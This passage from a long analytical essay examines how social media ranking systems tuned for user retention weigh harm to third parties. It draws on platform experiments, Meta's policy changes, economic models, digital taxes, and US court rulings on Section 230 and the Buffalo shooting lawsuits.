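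These errors matter more here than for clickbait because they harm the people the penalty is supposed to protect. If a platform demotes a mosque's warning about threats against it, the platform records a drop in harmful content even though the mosque's members are less safe. Language models can handle context better than a list of words. Jia and colleagues used one to judge whether a post promotes an attitude, which in principle separates a call for violence from a report about one. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, which still allows a lot of disagreement about individual posts.

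### Warmer feelings and fewer attacks

None of these tests has shown that a change in ranking reduces violence. YouTube counted watch time, the Bluesky researchers measured content and enjoyment, and the experiments on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured content, feelings and use. The last two covered violence only through survey questions about people's opinions. Piccardi and colleagues' dataset (2025) from the X experiment contains an index of support for partisan violence, based on four questions. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues asked whether it is ever acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders, and how far violence for political ends is justified. They found no significant effect on the answers, although polarisation fell.

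That null result is weak evidence, because the study could have missed a change as small as the one in polarisation. But it fits a wider doubt about the proxy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting political violence.

Under the German law on hate speech, attacks on refugees fell without any measured improvement in attitudes. If the German and American results are both right, warmth towards a group is a poor substitute for its safety, and the amount of hateful material people see may be a better one. However, platforms in Germany removed posts under threat of large fines, and demoting posts may not work as well.

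The German law had its largest effect on attacks with several perpetrators, so another possible proxy is the presence of posts that recruit people or arrange meetings, and of recommendations that bring hostile strangers together. The experiments on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed which posts and comments people saw, but not which groups and friends the platforms suggested to them.

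## Would a platform give weight to the harm of its own accord?

YouTube and Facebook both began demoting some harmful posts though no American law required it. The penalty weight λ, the retention a platform gives up to avoid one unit of predicted harm, is therefore not always zero. Cunningham writes that platforms are clearly willing to lose some daily users to limit sensitive content, and that they often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation.

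Since sensitive content has so little effect on retention, a wish to keep users can't explain that much spending. Some of it goes on meeting legal requirements, such as removing images of child abuse. Beyond that, Cunningham says, managers often feel a moral duty not to spread harmful material and want to avoid trouble with people whose cooperation the company needs.

### How harm comes back as a cost

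Advertisers don't want their names beside a racist post, and they can spend their money elsewhere. Apple and Google control the app stores most people use. Both removed the social network Parler in January 2021, days after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Bad press worries investors and gives politicians a reason to regulate.

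Staff can protest or leave. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a virtual walkout in June 2020, after Mark Zuckerberg declined to remove a post by Trump that civil rights groups saw as a threat of violence against protesters. In an internal survey that November, about half of employees thought Facebook had a positive impact on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier in the year, and fewer intended to stay.

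These pressures give harm to third parties a weight of roughly

λ = (chance that someone traces the harm to the platform) × (what the company then loses, in visits)

Suppose the publicity after an assault is traced to its platform harms a company as much as losing 5 million visits. If journalists trace one assault in 1,000, λ is 5,000 visits per assault. The chance of tracing is close to one for a mass shooting whose perpetrator names the platform in a manifesto, but close to zero for a beating by a man who never mentions what he watched, although the victim may be just as badly hurt.

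Companies therefore have the most reason to prevent harm that outsiders can see. Roose (2020), in *On Election Day, Facebook and Twitter Did Better*, writes that social media executives had spent four years obsessed with avoiding blame for wrecking another American election. No comparable fear of blame protected the Rohingya in Myanmar, a small advertising market that few Western journalists covered.

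A company can also relieve pressure from advertisers without reducing the harm. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, the advertising agency Code3 (2025) suggested that brands wanting more safeguards hire a firm such as Zefr for extra "brand suitability" measures. If such a tool keeps a car advert away from a hateful video, the carmaker has less to complain about, but the video still reaches the same viewers.

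However, Cunningham says platforms don't want people to see them judging sensitive content, especially when it is political, even though they want less of it. They often demote content shared in a pattern that tends to accompany hate speech or misinformation, when it would be more accurate to use that pattern as one input to a classifier and demote what the classifier finds. In 2020 Facebook told engineers working on its feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk only about user preferences. This caution makes platforms less accurate at predicting harm, so they lose more retention for each unit of harm they avoid.

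### The "bad for the world" test

In November 2020, a team at Facebook shared the results of tests called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. Roose and colleagues reviewed a summary. The team had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move "bad" posts down the feed.

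People then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each opening a session, and executives watch the number of sessions very closely. According to the summary, the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

In the second experiment, the model demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

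Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. Neither point contradicts the team, which wrote in its own summary that it tried a weaker approach because sessions fell.

This is how a company would behave if it wanted to reduce harm as far as possible without losing visits. Such a company can still prevent some harm. In the earlier worked example, halving the excess harm gave up only 0.5% of the gain from ranking for retention. If that ranking adds 5% to daily users, the loss is 0.025% of users, which many tests would miss. But the company will reject any change that measurably reduces visits, however much harm it would prevent.

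Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell, so nobody can work out how much weight Facebook's decision implicitly gave to the harm. The survey question is also an imprecise measure of danger to others, since people may call a post "bad for the world" because it is depressing or they disagree with it.

Political risk seems to have limited another project, a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. Facebook used it in groups but not on pages. Two people familiar with the discussions said this was because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed that. He said the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that anyone could bury a page by spamming it with abuse. His objection is reasonable whatever the motive was, because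 such spam would be an easy way to manipulate the score.

### Emergency measures in 2020

Facebook had prepared "break the glass" measures in case the 2020 election result was disputed. A few days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret scores for the quality of news publishers' journalism. CNN and NPR became more visible, while the hyper-partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

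In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 emergency changes to the feed. Using data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. The changes overlapped with the large experiment on chronological feeds that found no effect on political attitudes, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic one that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

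People disagree about why the measures ended. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, said Facebook had turned them off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to an internal spreadsheet, the company had rolled back as many as 22 measures after the vote. Fortune (2021) reported that the leaked documents also suggest Facebook didn't use its most powerful measures until after the violence at the Capitol had begun.

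Rosen (2021) gave the company's answer in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He wrote that Facebook turned some measures off gradually as warning signs, such as spikes in reported content, returned to earlier levels, and kept many in place until the inauguration. He called it absurd to blame the attack on how the company had handled one set of measures, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. He added that Facebook had made a lasting change from late 2019 by phasing out models that favoured political posts it expected people to reshare.

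Rosen's account is consistent with a fixed limit on harm, under which a platform accepts a greater loss of retention while the danger is high and a smaller one afterwards. The spreadsheet confirms that Facebook withdrew measures but doesn't give the reason. However, Rosen's warning signs could miss some of the harm. According to Fortune, Facebook concluded in its own analysis that its early focus on individual violations had made it miss the harm in the broader network of "Stop the Steal" groups, which were spreading the claim that Trump had really won. A count of reported posts could fall while those groups kept organising.

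### What Meta switched off in 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on speech about immigrants and transgender people. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had "pushed to censor more and more".

Meta also told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025), which relied on sources and an internal document. Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. It declined to comment but pointed to a blog post, in which it said it was removing most demotions of content that its systems only predicted might break the rules.

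Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* says Zuckerberg acted out of fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with high error rates. If so, the threat of government action can lower λ as well as raise it.

A watchdog, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, later examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives these counts:

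| Type of comment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

A Meta spokesman said in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) that the company couldn't address the claims because it hadn't received the report before publication, but that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". That statement and the watchdog's finding could both be true, because Meta measures prevalence across its platforms, and comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see there. Although the watchdog's comparison has no control group, and a new administration would probably have attracted more abuse under the old rules too, a fourfold rise in threats is hard to dismiss.

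Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook have risen. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 and 0.09% in early 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives 0.20–0.21% for the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed much of an earlier increase to changes in how reviewers label samples. The category can include war footage, so it is a poor measure of incitement.

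Such figures leave out a benefit of the policy. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Those mistakes had silenced people who had broken no rule.

### What economic models predict

Would a different business model help? Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, compare platforms that live on advertising with platforms that charge a subscription. In their model, each user chooses how much time q to spend so as to maximise

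u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

Here u is the user's enjoyment, h the share of harmful content, a the amount of advertising and w the value of the user's time. Harmful content lowers u but can make each extra minute more tempting, as an infuriating argument does. The user then stays longer and ends up worse off. A platform funded by adverts earns more from the extra minutes. A subscription platform earns nothing extra from them and has to charge less because people enjoy the service less, so it has no incentive to show harmful content.

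In an appendix, however, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that the incentive can return under subscription if harmful content makes users more active and other users value that activity. They also show that an advertising platform may profit from promoting harmful content while publicly removing some of it, because users may like to see rule-breakers punished.

The harm in this model falls on users. Suppose instead that a subscriber would pay $10 a month for an ordinary feed and $11 for one that also has videos vilifying a minority he dislikes. A subscription platform then earns an extra dollar a month by showing him the videos, so switching to subscriptions does not protect the minority.

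Competition would not reliably make a platform give weight to the harm either. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a rival. Some users are careful, meaning they consider the effects of harmful content when choosing between the two, and the rest are naive. If careful users are scarce, the dominant platform shows as much harmful content as it can to the naive ones, and making the rival stronger helps nobody. If careful users leave the dominant platform, it may show more harmful content to those who remain. Even the careful users in this model care only about harm to themselves, so harm to a third party gives them no reason to switch.

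Sometimes a platform gains directly from making outsiders worse off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real payments and more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks if everyone else kept it. But they would have paid $24 for everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, to give it up together. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6.

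On those averages, a student who quit TikTok by herself would be $79 worse off than if it disappeared from campus, because she would lose $55 and miss out on the $24 gain. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. People use the product to avoid being left out, and the more people use it, the worse it is to be left out. A company can therefore gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product, and a system tuned for retention would in effect put a negative λ on this harm.

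The sample covers only students, and their answers aren't entirely consistent. In the payment task, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. Exclusion is also a much milder harm than violence. Still, the experiment shows that high retention can coexist with widespread regret, so companies can't treat return visits as proof that a platform does more good than harm.

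### Taxing the harm

Economists' standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou. Whoever causes an external cost pays a tax equal to that cost. If each return visit is worth v dollars to a company and it pays t dollars for each unit of harm, it will maximise

vR − tH

which leads to the same choices as maximising R − (t/v)H. The tax has set λ at t/v. With a visit worth two cents and a tax of $100,000 for each serious assault, λ would be 5 million visits. The company could decide for itself whether to change the feed, the group suggestions or something else.

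However, the tax office would have to know how many assaults the recommendations had caused, and even the platforms' own experiments are too small to show that. A cruder option is to tax advertising revenue. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) discusses such a tax and raises the main objection, which is that the tax falls on engagement in general and does not depend on how harmful the content is.

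If the government takes 5% of revenue, the company keeps 0.95vR. The ranking that maximises 0.95vR also maximises R, so the tax leaves λ at zero. It could raise money for victims, or shrink the platform by making some services unprofitable. It could also reduce spending on moderation, because the company would keep less of the revenue that moderation brings in.

Austria introduced a 5% tax on large companies' online advertising revenue in 2020. Maryland enacted a digital advertising tax in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Neither tax bases its rate on what the company recommends. A bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts would tax social media firms and spend the money on education and wellness programmes.

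Bursztyn and colleagues favour some tax on use in principle, at least for the students they studied, but list practical problems. Firms might hide the tax from users or pay them to offset it, and legislators would have to decide whether every platform should pay the same rate. A tax on use also hurts people who value the platform and lose some of their contacts.

A government could instead tie the rate to harm. It might charge 2% of revenue, plus one percentage point for every 0.1% of views that independent auditors class as incitement to violence. Companies would then have a reason to change their ranking, but also a reason to satisfy the auditors' definition and ignore any harm it leaves out. The government would also be charging companies for carrying a category of speech.

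### Who may set the weight?

The company knows its own system and can change it within days, as Facebook did after the 2020 election. Newspapers also choose what to put on the front page without asking permission. The free-expression objection is that one executive would decide how visible other people's speech is in a feed that more than two billion people use, and most people whose posts he demoted would never find out. Meta's Oversight Board reviews its content decisions, but Meta decides whether to adopt the board's recommendations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations to which it has responded.

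**Users** could each choose how strongly to filter their own feeds. Bursztyn and colleagues mention Mastodon, a non-profit network that lets users tune its recommendation algorithms. This option fits best with free expression, because nobody else decides what a reader sees. But it doesn't protect third parties, because a viewer who is drifting towards violence can set his own weight on harm (λ) to zero. If users instead vote on a single weight for everyone, the majority can bury opinions that are merely unpopular, a risk that the "bad for the world" survey also carried.

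Elected bodies could set the weight a ranking system gives to harm. People with no account can still vote, and governments already put a value on preventing deaths when they plan roads. But a government might call its critics harmful. Zuckerberg has complained that the Biden administration pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and the company loosened its rules in 2025 as Trump returned to power. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed those changes because they closely followed its own recommendations. Anyone who distrusts either administration has reason to worry about letting the next one set the weight.

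The groups that could represent outsiders, such as mosques and refugee organisations, have the most at stake when a platform ignores threats. The free-expression objection is that some of these groups might use the weight given to harm against people who criticise a religion or oppose immigration. A high weight can also silence the communities themselves. The digital rights group EFF (2025), which also supported moves towards freer expression at Meta, cited a report that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content through moderation mistakes.

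Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much retention a platform should give up to prevent an injury, because they answer to people outside the platform as well as to its users. They have a much weaker claim to decide which posts are dangerous. A legislature could set the value of preventing an assault and leave independent researchers to estimate which recommendations raise the risk. Communities that receive threats could check the classifier's mistakes, and users could choose a stricter filter but not a weaker one. The penalty would still reduce the audience for some lawful posts that harmed nobody.

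## Does the law make platforms bear the cost?

Courts can also make companies pay for harm to third parties. If a company expected to pay damages whenever its recommendations contributed to an assault, it would have a reason to predict and prevent such assaults, much as it would under a tax. Survivors of the Buffalo shooting and relatives of the dead sought such damages in New York, and lost in the state's highest court in November 2026.

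### Suing over the design

They had brought four lawsuits against the attacker's parents, several others, and the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Google, YouTube, Discord, Reddit, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan. According to a state appeal court's majority opinion in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Lindley, 2025), the attacker had used all of these companies' platforms before or during the shooting.

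The plaintiffs' central claim was strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They said that recommendation algorithms had fed the attacker a steady stream of racist and violent material and addicted him to the platforms, which isolated and radicalised him. They recognised that 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snapchat don't use such algorithms, so against those services they relied on other features they called addictive, such as the badges, streaks and trophies that some platforms give frequent users.

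They also conceded that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the racist material itself, and that nobody could hold the companies liable merely for publishing it. They argued that the companies had designed a dangerous product, and suggested safer designs, including feeds that end, no autoplay, fewer notifications at night, better parental controls and accounts that are easier to delete.

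None of those changes requires a platform to judge a post. They would probably reduce retention, R, but would not add a term for harm to third parties, H. A video vilifying a minority could still rank first in a shorter feed. The plaintiffs had good reason to ask for such changes, because American law makes it very hard to sue a platform over what its users post.

### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. As Lindley sets out the test, it protects a company when three conditions hold:

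- the company provides an interactive computer service
- the plaintiff wants to treat it as a publisher or speaker
- the information at issue came from somebody else

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy liable for defamatory posts. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened out some offensive material. Under that rule, the safest policy for a company was not to look at what people posted. A platform has to look at posts to apply a harm penalty, so without some protection like Section 230, adding one might increase its legal risk.

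In March 2024, a trial judge let lawsuits against social media companies over the 2022 Buffalo shooting continue. An appeal court dismissed them by three votes to two in July 2025. The majority reasoned that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. It followed Force v. Facebook, a 2019 federal decision against victims of Hamas attacks who had sued over Facebook's recommendations.

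He also relied on M.P. v. Meta, which was almost the same case. A white supremacist murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. A victim's child sued Facebook, alleging that its algorithm, designed to increase engagement and profit, had radicalised the killer. In February 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal, comparing the algorithm to newspaper editors choosing what to put on the front page. The US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2025.

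One federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled the other way in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), after a child died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. Earlier that year, in Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court had described curating a feed as a platform's own expressive activity. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only other people's speech, so the court held that it didn't protect TikTok.

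Lindley objected that if recommending a post makes it the platform's own speech, any platform with a ranked feed is liable for every defamatory post it recommends, which is the result Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), a law firm's note on the decision, describes a growing list of courts that disagree with Anderson.

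### Is a retention-driven feed free speech?

Lindley added that the companies had a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in their favour, because the plaintiffs would lose even if Anderson were right. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the First Amendment protects it.

The free-speech part of that argument is weaker than the Section 230 part. The Supreme Court did not need the passages he relied on to decide Moody, so they don't bind other courts. The Court also said it was not considering feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards for content. That fairly describes a feed that optimises only retention. X's main ranking score, for example, is a weighted sum of the viewer's predicted actions.

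He replied that the Buffalo plaintiffs had alleged that the companies chose material to maximise the attacker's engagement, not that the feeds responded solely to his behaviour. The difference seems small, because a platform learns what will engage someone mainly from how that person and similar people have behaved. If a future court takes the exception seriously, a platform that considers only predicted behaviour may have weaker protection than one that also applies its own judgement about harm. Free-speech law would then give companies a small reason to add a harm penalty.

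Justice Nowak, writing for the two judges who disagreed with Lindley, objected to the comparison with newspapers because a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone. A feed shows one person puppies and another white nationalism, without either knowing what the other sees. He also thought the free-speech argument would override much of ordinary injury law. A doctor who fails to explain the risks of an operation is also making a choice about speech, but patients can still sue.

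### Cat videos

The majority's most damaging point was that the plaintiffs could not show that addiction caused the murders without relying on the content the attacker saw. As Lindley wrote, they did not allege that the attacker would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Because their case depended on the content, Section 230 barred it.

This is a problem for almost anyone who sues a platform over a radicalised viewer. The plaintiff needs the content to explain the violence, but has to leave it out to avoid Section 230. A user who sues over his own addiction can avoid this problem, because losing sleep, schoolwork and friends is an injury even if he was only watching cat videos. In a footnote, Lindley observed that the addiction cases cited by the Buffalo plaintiffs all concerned harm to users.

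Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, and young people drove recklessly to record high speeds. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't apply, because Snap had made the filter and the danger came from the filter itself, not from anything users posted. Nowak thought notifications in the middle of the night were no different. The comparison works if the harm is lost sleep, but notifications are a much more remote cause of mass murder.

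### The ruling of November 2026

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, scheduled the case for 15 September 2026. The questions listed in its *Case Issue Statements* (2026) include whether social media platforms are products and whether the plaintiffs adequately alleged proximate cause, which requires that an injury be a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. This requirement can rule out liability even when the defendant's conduct contributed to the injury.

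On 23 November the court upheld the dismissals by four votes to three. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on proximate cause and did not decide whether Section 230 applied. It held that, even if everything in the complaints was true, the attacker's actions were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed and run their platforms, and were so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain.

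The claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed for a different reason. The plaintiffs argued that Section 230 didn't protect those services because they had addictive features, but according to the majority, the plaintiffs never specified those features. The lower court's Section 230 ruling therefore stood for those four companies. News reports have blurred this distinction. *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, says the court let stand a ruling that Google, Meta and others were immune. The state's highest court let the dismissal stand but did not adopt the lower court's reasoning about Meta, Google and Reddit.

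In a footnote, the majority further limited its conclusion to the "unusual facts of this case", in which the allegedly addictive features had directly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs (quoted by the law professor Goldman, 2026, in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). So a New York teenager who sues over her own addiction can still argue every point.

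Goldman suspects that the majority added the footnote to win the vote of Judge Caitlin Halligan, who wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". She also had little doubt that a young user could show a sufficient connection between a platform's design and damage to her own mental health. But she did not think the shooting was a reasonably foreseeable result of the design, for these reasons:

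- The attacker had planned extensively, and the violence was extraordinary.
- She knew of no case in which a court had found that provocative content proximately caused someone to commit a violent crime.
- If a correlation between social media use and some type of harmful act were enough, liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least".
- The plaintiffs themselves accepted that racist content was a necessary link in the chain.

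Judge Jenny Rivera, for the three dissenters, would have let a jury decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to make it foreseeable to the companies that a defective product might trigger one. WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that the dissent also noted that the attacker had called himself an "addict" in his diary and written that his mental health had seriously degraded.

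Four of the seven judges thought the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a wrongful design, but Halligan's view of causation decided the case. The majority opinion is only six paragraphs long, and Goldman speculates that the long dissent began as the majority opinion before Halligan changed sides.

Rivera and Halligan were partly answering different questions. Nobody at YouTube could have foreseen that this particular teenager would drive more than 200 miles to a supermarket and open fire. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee, especially after Christchurch, that a few of them will be violent extremists, just as an insurer can predict fairly well how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A recommender system's objective concerns totals like these, whereas a court hearing one victim's claim looks at one chain of events.

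### The Supreme Court's terrorism cases

In 2023, the US Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In Gonzalez v. Google, the family of a student killed by Islamic State terrorists in Paris in 2015 argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In Twitter v. Taamneh, decided the same day, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. Both families relied on a law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism.

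The justices unanimously rejected the claim in Taamneh. The companies had let Islamic State use services that were open to everyone, and their algorithms matched its videos to interested users just as they matched any other video. The plaintiffs did not allege that the nightclub attacker had used the platforms. The court sent Gonzalez back to the lower court without ruling on Section 230, saying that the complaint seemed to state little if any plausible claim for relief.

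Taamneh was decided under a statute about knowingly helping terrorists, so it doesn't directly govern a claim that a product is defective. But its reasoning favours a company that leaves harm out of its algorithm's objective. The algorithms treated a terrorist's video like a cookery video, and the justices counted that indifference to content against the claim that the companies had knowingly assisted the attack. People who want platforms to take harm into account object to the same indifference.

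### The limits of proving one case at a time

Even if Congress repealed Section 230, judges stopped asking whether an attack was foreseeable, and researchers knew exactly how recommendations affect violence, victims would still have to show that the recommendations had probably caused their own injuries. In a civil court, this usually means showing a probability of more than 50%.

If recommendations multiply the number of attacks by k, the share of attacks that would not have happened without them is

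(k − 1) / k

Suppose there would be ten attacks a year without recommendations and there are twelve with them. Then k is 1.2, and any given attack has a one-in-six chance of being one of the extra two. Without other evidence, all twelve groups of victims lose, and the company pays nothing for the two attacks a year it caused. Victims start to win only when k is above 2, meaning that recommendations more than double the number of attacks. The earlier rough estimate from German data was that a change in ranking might prevent 2% of attacks, which would give each victim a 2% chance of being right that the ranking caused the attack.

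Evidence about an individual can raise that probability. A diary that traces an attack to one recommended channel might persuade a jury. Most cases have no such diary, and an attacker's own account may be unreliable, as in Christchurch.

Some courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals by dividing damages according to each company's share of the market or of the risk. If platforms paid one-sixth of the damages for each of the twelve attacks, they would pay for two attacks in total, which is the correct amount. But this requires knowing k, which even the largest platforms could measure by experiment only for fairly common offences.

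### When the injured person is the user

Users have had more success. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. This is the cat-video argument again, but it is weaker here because a jury can believe that endless scrolling and notifications kept her awake whatever she was watching.

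More than 30 state attorneys general, including New York's, are also suing several of the companies in a federal court in California. Nowak called their product-liability claims under New York law virtually identical to those in the Buffalo case and noted that the court had allowed them to proceed.

American law therefore now seems to give companies a stronger reason to prevent harm to users than harm to anyone else. Expected damages set the penalty weight λ, just as a tax on harm would.

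Suppose a visit is again worth two cents, damages for a serious injury are $5 million, and one injured user in 1,000 wins a case. A company that responded only to lawsuits should then be willing to give up as many as 250,000 visits to prevent one such injury. If people attacked by a radicalised viewer have no chance of winning, the company would not give up any visits to prevent an equally serious injury to one of them.

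This is broadly right for violence that follows from what somebody watched, but the New York decision binds only New York's courts, and four of the seven judges found fault with the design. Companies also get bad publicity and lose advertising after a notorious attack, whoever wins in court.

The law doesn't reject every claim from a third party. In Maynard v. Snapchat (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that a driver using the speed filter had crashed into another car at more than 100 miles an hour, badly injuring a man who wasn't using the app. Georgia's Supreme Court held that they had adequately alleged that Snap owed him a duty to design the filter with reasonable care, because the filter encouraged speeding, which foreseeably injures people in other cars. Whether the injured person was a user therefore matters, but it matters at least as much whether the harm results from other people's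 speech and a deliberate crime, as harm from radicalisation nearly always does.

Protecting users could also protect others by accident. The Buffalo attacker wrote at two in the morning that he was addicted to his phone and couldn't stop consuming. If a platform had turned off night-time notifications to avoid lawsuits from teenagers, he might have spent a few hours less on it. But the cheapest responses to users' lawsuits are age checks, time limits and parental controls, which do nothing to prevent a healthy, well-rested adult from learning hatred on the platform.

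### Should platforms be liable for recommendations?

The case for liability is that platform companies can prevent the harm, while a victim in a supermarket can do nothing to make a feed safer. Nowak pointed out that the companies alone control the design of their platforms, earn their money from engagement, and are best placed to know about the dangers. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, which matter because outside researchers can't see what a recommender showed to whom. The Buffalo plaintiffs never reached the stage where the platforms would have had to hand over documents, because courts decide whether Section 230 applies as early as possible.

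In the plaintiffs' brief to the highest court, Gupta Wessler (2026) argued that Section 230 blocks only claims based on a publisher's duty not to publish unlawful content, which is separate from the duty to design a reasonably safe product. The firm also argued that the companies had materially contributed to the alleged illegality, and that *Moody* does not give blanket protection to algorithms that express nothing.

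The main argument against liability is that platforms would respond by removing lawful speech. Suppose a video about a war earns a platform $2,000 from a million viewers, and the company's lawyers see a one-in-10,000 chance that it will lead to a $50 million judgment. The expected cost is $5,000, so the company would lose money on average by keeping the video up. It would take the video down even if viewers had learned something valuable from it, because it would be liable for harm to outsiders but would receive little of the benefit to viewers.

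Lindley predicted that without Section 230's protection for algorithms, the internet would shrink over time into "mere message boards". The attacker in this case, however, traced his beliefs to a message board, 4chan. Lindley also cited a law professor's argument that immunity particularly helps people from poor and under-represented communities, because platforms can let them speak without worrying about being sued. Some ranking is unavoidable when there are far more posts than anyone can read, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the court. A rule that made platforms liable for ranking itself would cover nearly everything they do.

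A brief described on the page for the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) takes a middle position. It would keep immunity for recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to what makes the content illegal by doing more than amplifying it. The idea of material contribution comes from earlier cases. In 2008, a website for finding flatmates lost immunity for part of its service because it had helped to create the alleged discrimination. It required users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and whether they had children, then matched them by their answers.

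This test leaves ordinary ranking alone and avoids Anderson's problem with defamation, but it would do little for people in Buffalo. The videos and posts that radicalise someone are often lawful, so the platform has no illegality to contribute to, and showing them to a susceptible viewer thousands of times counts only as amplification. Under the Knight Institute's rule, platforms would still not be liable for most of the harm that a retention objective leaves out.

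Lawsuits may have a better chance against a platform's suggestions of people and groups than against its ranking of posts. In a partial dissent in the Force case, Chief Judge Katzmann argued that Facebook does more than publish when it suggests friends and groups, because it is "proactively creating networks of people". Lindley noted that the Buffalo plaintiffs had made no such claim. Germany's law against hate speech reduced attacks by several perpetrators more than other attacks, which suggests that these networks matter. A victim of such a group would still have to prove proximate cause, but it is easier to foresee that militants whom a platform has introduced to each other will act together than that a solitary viewer will kill.

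New York's Attorney General also filed a friend-of-the-court brief in July 2026 and asked for ten minutes to address the judges (New York State Attorney General, 2026). A broad ruling on Section 230 or on what counts as a product could have damaged the state's own case in California about harm to young users. The majority left that case largely untouched by deciding on causation and adding the footnote.

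### Europe's duty to assess risk

Regulators can require a company to reduce a risk without proof that the company caused a particular injury. Factories and airlines already work under such rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes this approach to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

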